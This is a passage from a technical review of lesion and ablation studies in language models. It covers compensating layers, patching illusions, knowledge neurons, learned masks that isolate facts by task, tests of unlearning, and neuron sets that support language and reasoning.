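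Mean ablation would leave this example unchanged. Resampling instead replaces the component's output with its output from a different prompt. This keeps each component's values realistic, but it can insert a wrong answer, and the result depends on which other prompt is used.

### Later layers that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing a layer can also cause other layers to change what they do. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output from each of 15 other prompts, then averaged the results to reduce noise.

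The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect, estimated by direct logit attribution, is the layer's own contribution to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when they remove the layer and let the later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

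In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers normally lower the score of the top answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. For layers in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, although an earlier study of GPT-2 had suggested that such backup behaviour comes from dropout.

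Part of the compensation may come from how layers normally work. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The strength of this correction depends on how strongly the previous layer writes, so weakening that layer should weaken the correction. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so lesion results from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

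Removing part of a model can create a dissociation between two tasks that depend on it equally, if later layers compensate more in one task than in the other. Suppose part X adds 10 points to the right answer's score in both tasks, and the right answer leads by 5. When a researcher removes X, later layers restore 7 points in task B and none in task A. The right answer now trails by 5 points in A but still leads by 2 in B. Measuring X's direct effect on the score in each task would show that it contributed the same amount to both.

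### Patches that open a dormant path

Compensation hides a part of the model that matters, but patching can make an irrelevant part look important, especially when it changes only one direction of an activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons. The first has an activation of $1$ on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and $-1$ on one about the Colosseum, but its output weights are zero. The second could make "Paris" a more likely answer, but its activation is $0$ on both prompts. The layer therefore contributes nothing to either answer.

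Now patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The two activations have components $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ along $v$, a difference of $\sqrt2$, so the patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2\, v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The silent neuron is now active and the model answers "Paris", as if $v$ stored the landmark's location. Patching either neuron separately, or the whole layer, would change nothing. Deleting the component along $v$ isn't a reliable check, because it turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, -0.5)$, which changes the silent neuron too.

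This can happen in real MLP layers because many directions of activation have no effect on the layer's output. The 12-layer GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer and only 768 entries in its residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect. Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions in a task about identifying names and in factual recall. They also show that patches along these directions correspond approximately to rank-one weight edits, which helps explain why edits can succeed in layers that don't hold the fact.

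Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can qualify. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same mathematics. Makelov and colleagues note that the layer could also be described as containing two directions that both carry the location and whose effects normally cancel, but they find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs. Under either description, the patch shows that the direction can control the answer, but doesn't show that the intact layer was supplying the answer.

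### Searching until something looks selective

There are more than $10^{125}$ ways to choose 37 (0.1%) of GPT-2's 36,864 neurons. With so many possible masks, a search can find one that fits the test questions by chance.

Suppose each task has ten questions, and each mask makes the model fail any given question with probability one half. The chance that a given mask makes the model fail all ten questions in task A but none in task B is one in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. A search through ten million masks would find about ten with this perfect dissociation. On new questions, the model would score about 50% on both tasks with any of these masks.

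Testing on new questions can identify masks that affected the original questions by chance, but not masks that cause a consistent failure without removing the facts. For example, a mask could make the model answer every question about capitals with "the" by disrupting how it reads the word "capital". The effect would generalize perfectly to new questions about capitals, even though every fact about them remained in the model.

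### Controls

Each of these faults calls for a different control, and no single control covers them all.

- Remove many random sets with the same number and types of components, and compare the chosen set with the whole range of results. If a search chose the set, run the same search on random subsets of the model as well, so that the comparison has the same freedom to fit the data.
- Match the tasks for difficulty. Equal accuracy in the intact model is not enough, because two tasks at 80% can need different shares of the same pool. Random damage of increasing size shows which task fails first. The facts should also be about equally common in the training text. In one of Bullinaria's networks, irregular items that appeared 20 times as often as regular ones survived damage better, although regular items are otherwise more robust.
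- Test on held-out prompts with new facts and new wordings, and look at the wrong answers as well as the accuracy.
- Repeat the ablation with zero, the mean and resampled values. If only zeroing produces the dissociation, abnormal activations are the likely cause.
- Test sufficiency by keeping the chosen part and ablating the rest. The Donkey Kong transistor would fail immediately. A set of neurons in a language model usually needs the embeddings and attention too, so a fair test keeps those and compares the chosen neurons with random ones in the same setting.
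- Repeat the search with different random starts and different training prompts. Two random sets of 37 neurons from GPT-2 would share 0.04 neurons on average, so even a few shared neurons would be evidence of a stable result. If the searches find separate sets that all work equally well, none of them is the only place the task depends on.

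## Removing the parameters behind one fact, task by task

To test whether a model needs certain weights to recall a fact, removing them is more direct than editing them. The hard part is choosing which weights to remove. Some researchers score neurons one at a time, while others train a mask that selects a set of neurons or weights together.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT, a 12-layer model with 36,864 neurons that fills in blanks, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they estimated how much its activation at the blank contributes to the right answer. Let $\bar w_i$ be the normal activation of neuron $i$, and let $P_i(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when the neuron has activation $w$ instead. The attribution score is

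$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar w_i \int_0^1 P_i'(\alpha\, \bar w_i)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, its exact value is $P_i(\bar w_i) - P_i(0)$, so the score is how much the probability would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero.

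A neuron can score highly because of a prompt's wording, so the researchers compared several prompts about the same fact. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. They then kept the neurons selected for at least about 70% of the prompts, adjusting this percentage until each relation had an average of two to five neurons per fact. The search covered 27,738 facts and 34 relations, with about nine wordings per relation.

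"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Two facts shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activations lowered the probability by 1.5%.

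The drop is unsurprising, because the score already measures the effect of zeroing each neuron. The effect on other facts is more informative. To erase a whole relation, Dai and colleagues zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts. Erasing places of birth raised their perplexity from 1,450 to 2,996, but that of other relations only from 120.3 to 121.6. Erasing work locations raised their perplexity by 141% and that of other relations by 10%. These effects are selective, but the model had little knowledge of birthplaces to begin with, since a perplexity of 1,450 means that it typically gave the right birthplace a probability of about 0.07%.

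They also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the output weights of about four neurons and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons.

Most of the neurons were in the top layers, whereas causal tracing in GPT-2 showed the largest effects in the middle layers. The two results come from activations at different words. Dai and colleagues examined only the blank, so they could not have found neurons that add a country's properties at the country's name.

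### Do the neurons hold facts or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar, using sentences that test whether BERT prefers "those horses" to "that horses". They found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "both" and "several", and raised the probability of most singular words.

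It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before a plural noun but is equally correct in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons track which words tend to occur together and store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

They also argue that the effects are too weak to support the claim that these neurons store knowledge. Removing number neurons changed BERT's choice of word in at most 5.2% of sentences. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. A 29% fall in probability often doesn't change the top answer. For example, an answer with a probability of 60% would fall to about 43% and might well remain first.

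The grammar experiment shows that the search is not specific to facts. The search ranks neurons by their effect on a probability, so it should find some for almost any distinction a researcher scores. The experiment doesn't show that the model stores its facts somewhere else.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge. Niu and colleagues expect a model that knows a fact to give the same answer when the wording changes. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "odontalgia", a medical word for toothache. If a model stored an association between a name and an answer that only some wordings activated, Dai and colleagues would call it a stored fact, while Niu and colleagues would call it a word pattern.

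### Finding data in a known place

A localization method is hard to check when nobody knows the right location. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, therefore wrote new information into a small, chosen set of weights and tested whether five methods could find those weights. Their second benchmark used text that models had memorized during pretraining. They removed the neurons each method selected and measured how much of the memorized text this deleted. Their released code covers GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

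All five methods could locate the data to some degree, and their rankings were consistent across the two benchmarks. The methods adapted from pruning, which normally shrinks networks by removing unneeded parts, did well on both. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), one of these methods identified fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, and removing them reduced memorization accuracy by 60%. However, even the successful methods selected neurons that were not specific to a single memorized sequence.

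The injection benchmark has a known answer because the researchers put the data in one place. Ordinary training can change every weight, so it may spread the same data widely or store it more than once. A method that finds all the injected weights could therefore still miss part of what a model learned in pretraining. The second benchmark reduces this concern because it used naturally memorized text and its results agreed with the first, but it only tests whether the selected neurons are necessary.

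### Training a mask

Scoring neurons one at a time can miss redundant neurons. If either of two neurons can produce "Paris" without the other, zeroing one changes nothing, so both receive an attribution score of zero, even though removing both would prevent recall. A learned mask can find such a pair because training the mask tests many combinations of neurons.

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, trained masks for small groups of related facts, such as "A house is a building". Each group had 11 to 40 facts. They left the model's weights unchanged and searched only the upper half of its layers. The procedure works as follows:

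1. Give each weight $\theta_i$ a trainable number $l_i$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a probability between 0 and 1.
2. At each training step, select weight $i$ for removal with probability $\sigma(l_i)$ and run the model without the selected weights.
3. Calculate a loss and adjust the numbers $l_i$ to reduce it. An on-off choice has no useful gradient, so the calculation substitutes the gradient of a smooth score.

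The loss has four parts, each with its own multiplier:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{other facts}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{size}}$$

The first part is smallest when the remaining model spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary for the target facts. The next two penalize any change from the original model's predictions for other facts and for Wikipedia text. The last part is the average of $\sigma(l_i)$, which is the expected share of weights removed.

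Bayazit and colleagues also trained masks that could only remove whole neurons. The results below are averages for GPT-2 small on facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The last three columns show changes in perplexity.

| Removed part | Share removed | Target facts (162.4 before) | Other facts (73.2 before) | Ordinary text (37.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen by a mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
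| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Neurons chosen by a mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Masks over single weights were far more selective than masks over neurons. Removing the chosen neurons harmed recall of other facts more than removing random neurons did, perhaps because many neurons help recall several facts. The weight masks also suppressed the target facts in 20 wordings that the researchers had not used in training.

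This selectivity depended on the terms that protect the model's other abilities. Without the term for other facts, the search found parameters whose removal hurt the model on factual prompts in general, raising perplexity by 21,141 on the target facts and by 1,698 on other facts.

The original model's knowledge was also weak. Its perplexity of 162 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.6% for the right answer, which the mask reduced to about 0.13%. The experiment therefore shows that a mask can weaken a group of associations, but few of them were facts the original model would have recalled correctly.

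### Does a model keep several copies of a fact?

Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search with three random seeds. Two weight masks for the same facts shared only 3% to 4% of their combined weights, though random masks of this size would share about 0.6%. Neuron masks overlapped by 34% to 44%, so how repeatable a location looks depends heavily on whether researchers remove weights or neurons.

The model does not appear to hold complete spare copies of each fact, although the low overlap between weight masks could suggest that it does. If it did, removing one mask should leave recall intact, but doing so raised the perplexity of the target facts by 379 on average in a comparison of three groups of facts. Removing the weights from all three masks raised it by 1,984, while removing only the weights they had in common raised it by 8.

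This pattern is consistent with recall of the fact depending on many small contributions. Each mask would remove different ones, so one mask weakens recall and all three together weaken it more. Applying all three masks also raised the perplexity of other facts by 45, compared with 0.7 for a single mask, so part of the larger effect was general damage.

Other evidence for redundancy is stronger. When Holmov and colleagues partly removed ROME's edits, the original answers often came back, so at least some information about those answers had survived the edits. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) cites an experiment by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt in which models stored copies of newly trained facts across layers. These copies supported different multi-step tasks, so two copies of the same fact may not be interchangeable.

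Further training can also reverse most of the effect of a removal. Bayazit and colleagues removed weights associated with 363 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, then fine-tuned the model on other questions. When fine-tuning changed only the output head, the model scored 22.8% on the 363 questions, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while the intact model scored 37.2% after the same training. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the gap was 3.6 points. The knowledge may have survived in a form that the damaged model could not use, or the training questions may have helped the model relearn it.

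### One fact in six tasks

All the experiments above use more or less one form of question to elicit a fact. Elhelo and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same parameters when the form of the question changes. They first studied when facts appear during training, without removing any parameters.

If every task draws on the same store, a model that learns a fact for one task should be able to use it in any other task it can already do. A test of this prediction used 105 public checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. It covered 230 facts from five relations, with ten wordings for each relation and task.

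The table gives shortened prompts for (France, capital-of, Paris). The last column is the share of facts, across all five relations, that appeared in that task by the expected checkpoint.

| Task | Prompt | Right answer | Appeared on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | Paris | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | Paris | 47.4% |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | Paris | 49.7% |
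| Multiple choice | The same question with Paris, Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia as options | The number next to Paris | 72.3% |
| Negative multiple choice | What is NOT the capital city of France? | The number next to the other city | 41.9% |
| Verification | The capital city of France is Paris. True or false? | True | 65.3% |

The expected checkpoint depends on when the model learned both the fact and the task. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives fact $f$ in task $t$, and $E(f,\bar t)$ the first at which it does so in any other task. Let $E(\cdot,t)$ be the first checkpoint at which it reliably gives at least 25% of all the facts in task $t$. A single store predicts that

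$$E(f,t) \le \max\bigl(E(f,\bar t),\; E(\cdot,t)\bigr)$$

"Reliably" means that the average probability of the right answer, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is certainty, is above 0.6. If the model can do multiple choice by step 99,000 and first answers the open question about France at step 120,000, it should also be able to choose Paris from the list by step 120,000.

Elhelo and colleagues excluded pairs that could not test the prediction, leaving 1,031 fact-task pairs, of which 47.9% failed. The failure rate was similar with a threshold of 0.4 (50.9%) or 0.8 (49.2%).

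The failures don't rule out a single store, because a weakly stored fact may be enough for one task but not for another. Choosing Paris from four cities requires less information than producing "Paris" from the whole vocabulary. The direction of the failures fits this explanation. Facts that the model first produced in completion appeared on time in the other tasks in 62% to 94% of cases. Facts it first gave in either kind of multiple choice appeared on time in tasks other than verification in only 3% to 42% of cases. Elhelo and colleagues also say this pattern is consistent with choice tasks requiring less knowledge.

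They then tested statistically whether the probability of a right answer is the product of one number for the fact and another for the task, and rejected this at every checkpoint. In the final model, interaction between fact and task accounted for 23% of the variance in the log probability of a right answer. But a single store can also produce such an interaction. Suppose a fact's strength is 4 or 0, a task's difficulty is 0 or 4, and the probability of a right answer is $\sigma(\text{strength} - \text{difficulty})$.

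| Invented probabilities | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly stored fact | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| Weakly stored fact | 50.0% | 1.8% |

Strengthening the fact multiplies the probability by about 2 in the easy task and 28 in the hard one. If the product rule held, the two factors would be equal. The test therefore rejects the product rule, but the tasks could still share a store in some other way.

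### A mask for each fact and task

The removal experiments are better evidence, because they can produce a double dissociation. Elhelo and colleagues adapted Bayazit and colleagues' method to find a separate set of MLP neurons and attention heads for each combination of fact and task. They dropped the completion task, which doesn't suit models trained to follow instructions, and added questions that need two steps. They used only facts that a model answered well in every task.

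For a target fact $f^*$ and task $t^*$, the mask minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{nec}} + L_{\text{suff}} + L_{\text{spec}} + \beta L_{\text{spar}}$$

The terms stand for necessity, sufficiency, specificity and sparsity. Take the open question about France. The necessity term is

$$L_{\text{nec}} = \bigl(p_m(f^*,t^*) - c\bigr)^2$$

where $p_m$ is the probability of the right answer after removing the selected parts and $c$ is the level of chance. This is 0 for open questions, 0.25 for multiple choice and 0.5 for tasks with two options. In the choice tasks, another term raises the total probability of the wrong options to $1-c$, so that the model chooses a wrong answer instead of losing the ability to choose.

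For sufficiency, the researchers replace "France" in the prompt with meaningless characters such as "xx". They run the model on this prompt but copy in the selected parts' activations from a run on the original prompt. If $q_m$ is the resulting probability of "Paris" and $p$ is its probability in the intact model with the original prompt, then

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \bigl(q_m(f^*,t^*) - p(f^*,t^*)\bigr)^2$$

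The specificity term protects open questions about other countries and the other tasks about France. Its part for removal is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{f' \ne f^*} \bigl(p_m(f',t^*) - p(f',t^*)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{t' \ne t^*} \bigl(p_m(f^*,t') - p(f^*,t')\bigr)^2$$

A similar part ensures that patching doesn't restore the answers to these other prompts. Finally, $L_{\text{spar}}$ is the share of attention heads selected plus the share of neurons selected.

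On OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected parts reduced accuracy by 29% to 89% on the target, depending on the task, and by at most 8% on other pairs. Patching restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by corrupting the subject. The figure can exceed 100% because a patched model may do slightly better than the original. The researchers measured these results on wordings they had not used to train the masks.

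The same pattern appeared in OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B, and in a smaller test of Gemma-2-27B. In the largest model, removal lowered accuracy on the targets by 10% to 93%, while accuracy on other pairs changed by at most 2%. The patching results included one clear exception. For official languages, the parts selected for filling in a blank also restored 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions, so the two tasks apparently use some of the same parts of the model to reach the answer.

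One mask can therefore stop the model from answering an open question about a fact but leave its multiple-choice answers intact, while another does the reverse. A single store of varying strength cannot explain both results. The evidence is weakest for verification, because the researchers trained and tested those masks only on true statements about the target fact, so a mask could succeed just by making the model more likely to answer "False" to statements about France.

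Elhelo and colleagues summarize how cleanly a mask isolates its target with an entanglement score:

$$\text{Ent}(f,t) = \tfrac13\bigl[(1-\Delta_{\text{target}}) + \bar\Delta_{\text{other facts}} + \bar\Delta_{\text{other tasks}}\bigr]$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the relative drop in accuracy on the target, and the other two terms are the average changes in accuracy on other facts and on other tasks. All three are adjusted for guessing. A mask that removes 80% of the target accuracy and changes accuracy on other facts by 3% and on other tasks by 5% scores $(0.20 + 0.03 + 0.05)/3$, or about 0.09. The average score was 0.21 for tasks in which the model chooses or judges an answer and 0.11 for tasks in which it produces one.

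The score rises when tasks share parameters, as its name suggests, but also when a mask is weak. A mask that removes 40% of the target accuracy and affects nothing else scores 0.20, while one that has no effect scores 0.33. Choice tasks may therefore average higher because their parameters overlap more with those of other tasks, or because the masks suppressed them less well. These explanations are hard to separate because the penalty for side effects can stop a mask from removing shared parameters.

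### Where the fact is stored, or how a task reaches it

Elhelo and colleagues interpret the masks as evidence that models encode a fact separately for each task. They argue that their results rule out a single store with different routes to it. The masks did not harm every task about France, as removing the store should, or open questions about every country, as removing the route those questions use should.

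Their argument depends on the model using the same route for every fact. Early MLP layers might instead add information about Paris to the vector at "France" in every task, with different neurons using it later. At the end of an open question, some later neurons might respond to that information combined with signs that the model has to write a city's name. In multiple choice, other neurons might respond when the information matches an option in the list. Removing either set of neurons could stop the model from doing one task for France without affecting other countries, even though both tasks use the same stored link between France and Paris.

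Elhelo and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say the distinction doesn't affect their conclusion, because a route specific to one fact must itself encode which fact it serves. They are right that some parameters would then be specific to both the fact and the task. But in the example, the later neurons only pass on or amplify an answer they receive, so they couldn't connect France with Paris if the early layers lost the link.

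The patching test doesn't show that the selected parts store the fact either. Sun and colleagues' objection to patching also applies here. The researchers copy activations from a run with "France" in the prompt, so these activations may already contain an answer that earlier layers looked up. Elhelo and colleagues themselves note that successful patching doesn't mean the selected parts fully encode the fact.

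Separate storage is more plausible for some pairs of tasks than for others. In a multiple-choice question, "Paris" is in the prompt, so the model could use the link from Paris to France as well as the link from France to Paris. In the MLP design by Huang and colleagues, different neurons store these two links. An open question and a sentence with a blank both require the link from France to Paris, so it is less clear why a model would store the fact separately for each.

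After the removal, the model can often still use the fact if it writes out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought reasoning). On questions about which country a landmark is in, removing a task's own parameters lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. At least part of the information must therefore still be in the remaining weights.

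Elhelo and colleagues suggest that reasoning uses the parts that belong to other tasks. To test this, they removed, for each fact, the parts selected for one other task, choosing the task whose parts caused the most damage when removed. Accuracy on direct answers fell by at most 8%, while accuracy with reasoning fell by 11% to 31%. This fits their explanation, but a long answer also gives damaged parts more chances to cause a mistake. Removing random sets of parts of the same size while the model reasons would help separate these two effects.

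One could test whether the tasks share a store by changing the early vector at "France" so that it encodes a different capital, then repeating all the tasks. If they do, the answers should change together. If only some answers change, the model must get the fact from elsewhere for the other tasks.

### When the masks may not overlap

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the masks for one fact in sequence and excluded from each mask any component that an earlier one had selected. The lack of overlap between these masks is therefore a result of the procedure.

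The restriction still makes the test harder, because if a fact depended on a few neurons and the first mask included them, later masks could not have used them. The researchers found effective masks for the other tasks anyway. But the specificity term already penalizes a first mask that includes parts the other tasks need, so the search tends to avoid a shared store even when there is one. The separate sets show that each task depends on some parts that the others can do without, though the tasks may also share parts.

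Elhelo and colleagues also trained masks without the restriction and got similar results. Masks for the same fact in different tasks now shared about 5% of their combined neurons, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. For attention heads, the overlap was 0.6%.

A comparison between two masks for the same fact and task is missing. Bayazit and colleagues found that weight masks for identical facts shared only 3% to 4% of their weights. If two masks for the open question about France also shared only 5% of their neurons, the low overlap between tasks would reflect the search, not the task. If they shared 40%, as the neuron masks of Bayazit and colleagues did, the difference between tasks would be much more convincing. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many suitable sets exist for each fact and task, and propose repeating the search after excluding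 the parts already found.

The researchers tested the masks on new wordings and on protected facts that included some they had not used in training. These held-out tests partly address the worry that a flexible search can find something selective in any large network. They show that the masks' effects are real, but they can't show that a mask is the only one that would work.

### Languages and experts

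The same comparison is possible across languages. Elhelo and colleagues cite findings that a model can develop either shared or separate representations of one fact in different languages. They also cite Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, who studied mixture-of-experts models. These models replace an MLP layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and use a router to send each token to a few of them. Bandarkar and colleagues used inconsistent answers across languages to identify experts critical for knowledge.

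An expert is a convenient unit to remove because the model already switches experts on and off. However, each expert contains many neurons, and the router may send tokens from different languages to different experts. An expert that is active when the model answers correctly in French, but not when it fails in Greek, could hold the fact or just help with French. To find out which, a researcher would need to remove the expert and check whether the model still recalls other facts that it knew in both languages.

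### Unlearning tested in one format

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some specified knowledge, such as private information about a person. Whether or not the masks find separate stores, they show that a model's failure to answer in one question format is poor evidence of unlearning. A model can fail an open question about a fact and still pick the answer from a list, so a developer who tests only open questions would wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

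A multiple-choice test can be wrong in the same way, because a model may choose the wrong option but still write the right answer when asked directly. Rewording the questions within one task doesn't solve this, since the masks in both studies also worked on new wordings. A test of unlearning should therefore include open, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, ask for the fact in both directions, and let the model reason before it answers. It should also repeat the questions after the model is fine-tuned on unrelated facts. If the answer returns, the unlearning procedure probably blocked access to the knowledge but left it in the weights.

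## Removing the neurons behind language, arithmetic and other abilities

A mask that removes one fact may work only because of some quirk in the questions about that fact. Abilities such as grammar and arithmetic allow a stricter test, because each covers many tasks. Researchers can use one arithmetic task to choose neurons, remove them, and see whether the model also gets worse at another arithmetic task.

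### A contrast from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. Only the sentences have grammar and meaning, so areas that respond more to them probably process language. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this contrast to 18 language models. They selected the units (single entries in the model's activations) that best distinguished sentences from the lists, then removed those units. The models became much worse at language tasks, whereas removing random units did little harm.

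The comparison with random units shows that the selected ones are necessary for language. A dissociation would also require another ability to remain intact after the selected units are removed. The team tried similar contrasts for reasoning and social understanding and found specialized units for these abilities in some models but not in others.

A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), casts more doubt on the method. It tested 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also take images as input. It used one contrast for mathematics and another for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Removing the units that responded least sometimes did more damage than removing those that responded most. Removing the units selected for mathematics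 often harmed theory of mind more than removing the units selected for theory of mind, the reverse of what a dissociation would show.

A strong response shows that information about the contrast reaches a unit, but not that later layers use that information to produce an answer.

### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues used a method called attribution patching, which takes into account both a neuron's response and its effect on the answer. It compares the two versions of a minimal pair and gives neuron $i$ the score

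$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each version, and $L$ is the pre-softmax score of the original version's answer minus that of the alternative version's answer. The derivative is the rate at which $L$ changes with the activation, so the product estimates how far $L$ would fall if the researchers replaced the original activation with the alternative one.

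Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on "The keys on the table" and 0.5 on "The key on the table", and the derivative is 0.4. Its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, so replacing the first activation with the second should reduce the lead of "are" over "is" by about 0.6. The estimate assumes that $L$ changes linearly with the activation, which is only approximately true. But it scores all the neurons at once, while patching them separately would take over a million runs per problem in models of this size.

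For each task, the researchers calculated the scores at the last token before the answer, added them up over all the problems, and took the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. Eight of their 46 tasks tested language, and 20 tested formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. These four domains correspond to separate networks in the human brain.

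The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons they share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random sets of the same size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

Grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). Grouping them by prompt similarity gave at most 0.39, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the whole pattern.

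### Four domains, two directions

Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's neurons while the model worked on a different task, because overlap does not show that the neurons matter. They never tested a set of neurons on the task used to select it, so the results do not simply restate the selection scores. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains | Accuracy lost in this domain from replacing other domains' neurons |
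|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The overall average loss is 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them, but formal reasoning weighs heavily in these averages. Its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be about 19%.

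Language and formal reasoning show a double dissociation. Replacing language neurons harmed language and almost nothing else, while replacing formal-reasoning neurons harmed formal reasoning but largely spared language. Fragility can't explain the large drop in formal reasoning, because performance fell only 1.9% when the replaced neurons came from other domains. Fragility was a plausible explanation because arithmetic also suffers when researchers remove weight directions that barely affect the average loss.

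Physical reasoning shows the same pattern, with more damage to other domains. For social reasoning, the differences were not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146), so these averages don't establish a double dissociation.

Even where the double dissociation holds, each ability need not have its own store, as Plaut's networks showed.

### What happens when the neurons are silent

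The replaced activations come from a problem with a different answer, so they push the model towards a wrong answer, while deleting the neurons from the weights would only remove information. Han and colleagues compared replacing the activations, deleting the neurons and fixing each activation at its mean in Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Alternative activations | Mean activations | Zero |
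|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9% | 8.0% | 6.2% |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Social reasoning | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

With mean or zero ablation, the average losses across domains were at most 1.3%, so a model without these neurons keeps most of each ability. The double dissociation between language and formal reasoning also appears in the weights, but it is much smaller there than in the main figures.

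Selectivity also depends on how many neurons the researchers choose. In the same model, replacing the activations of the top 0.05% of neurons for a domain lowered accuracy by 15.0% in that domain and about 1.2% in others. With the top 5%, the losses were 43.0% and 16.6%. The strongest neurons are fairly specific to a domain, but an ability also uses many weaker neurons that other domains use too.

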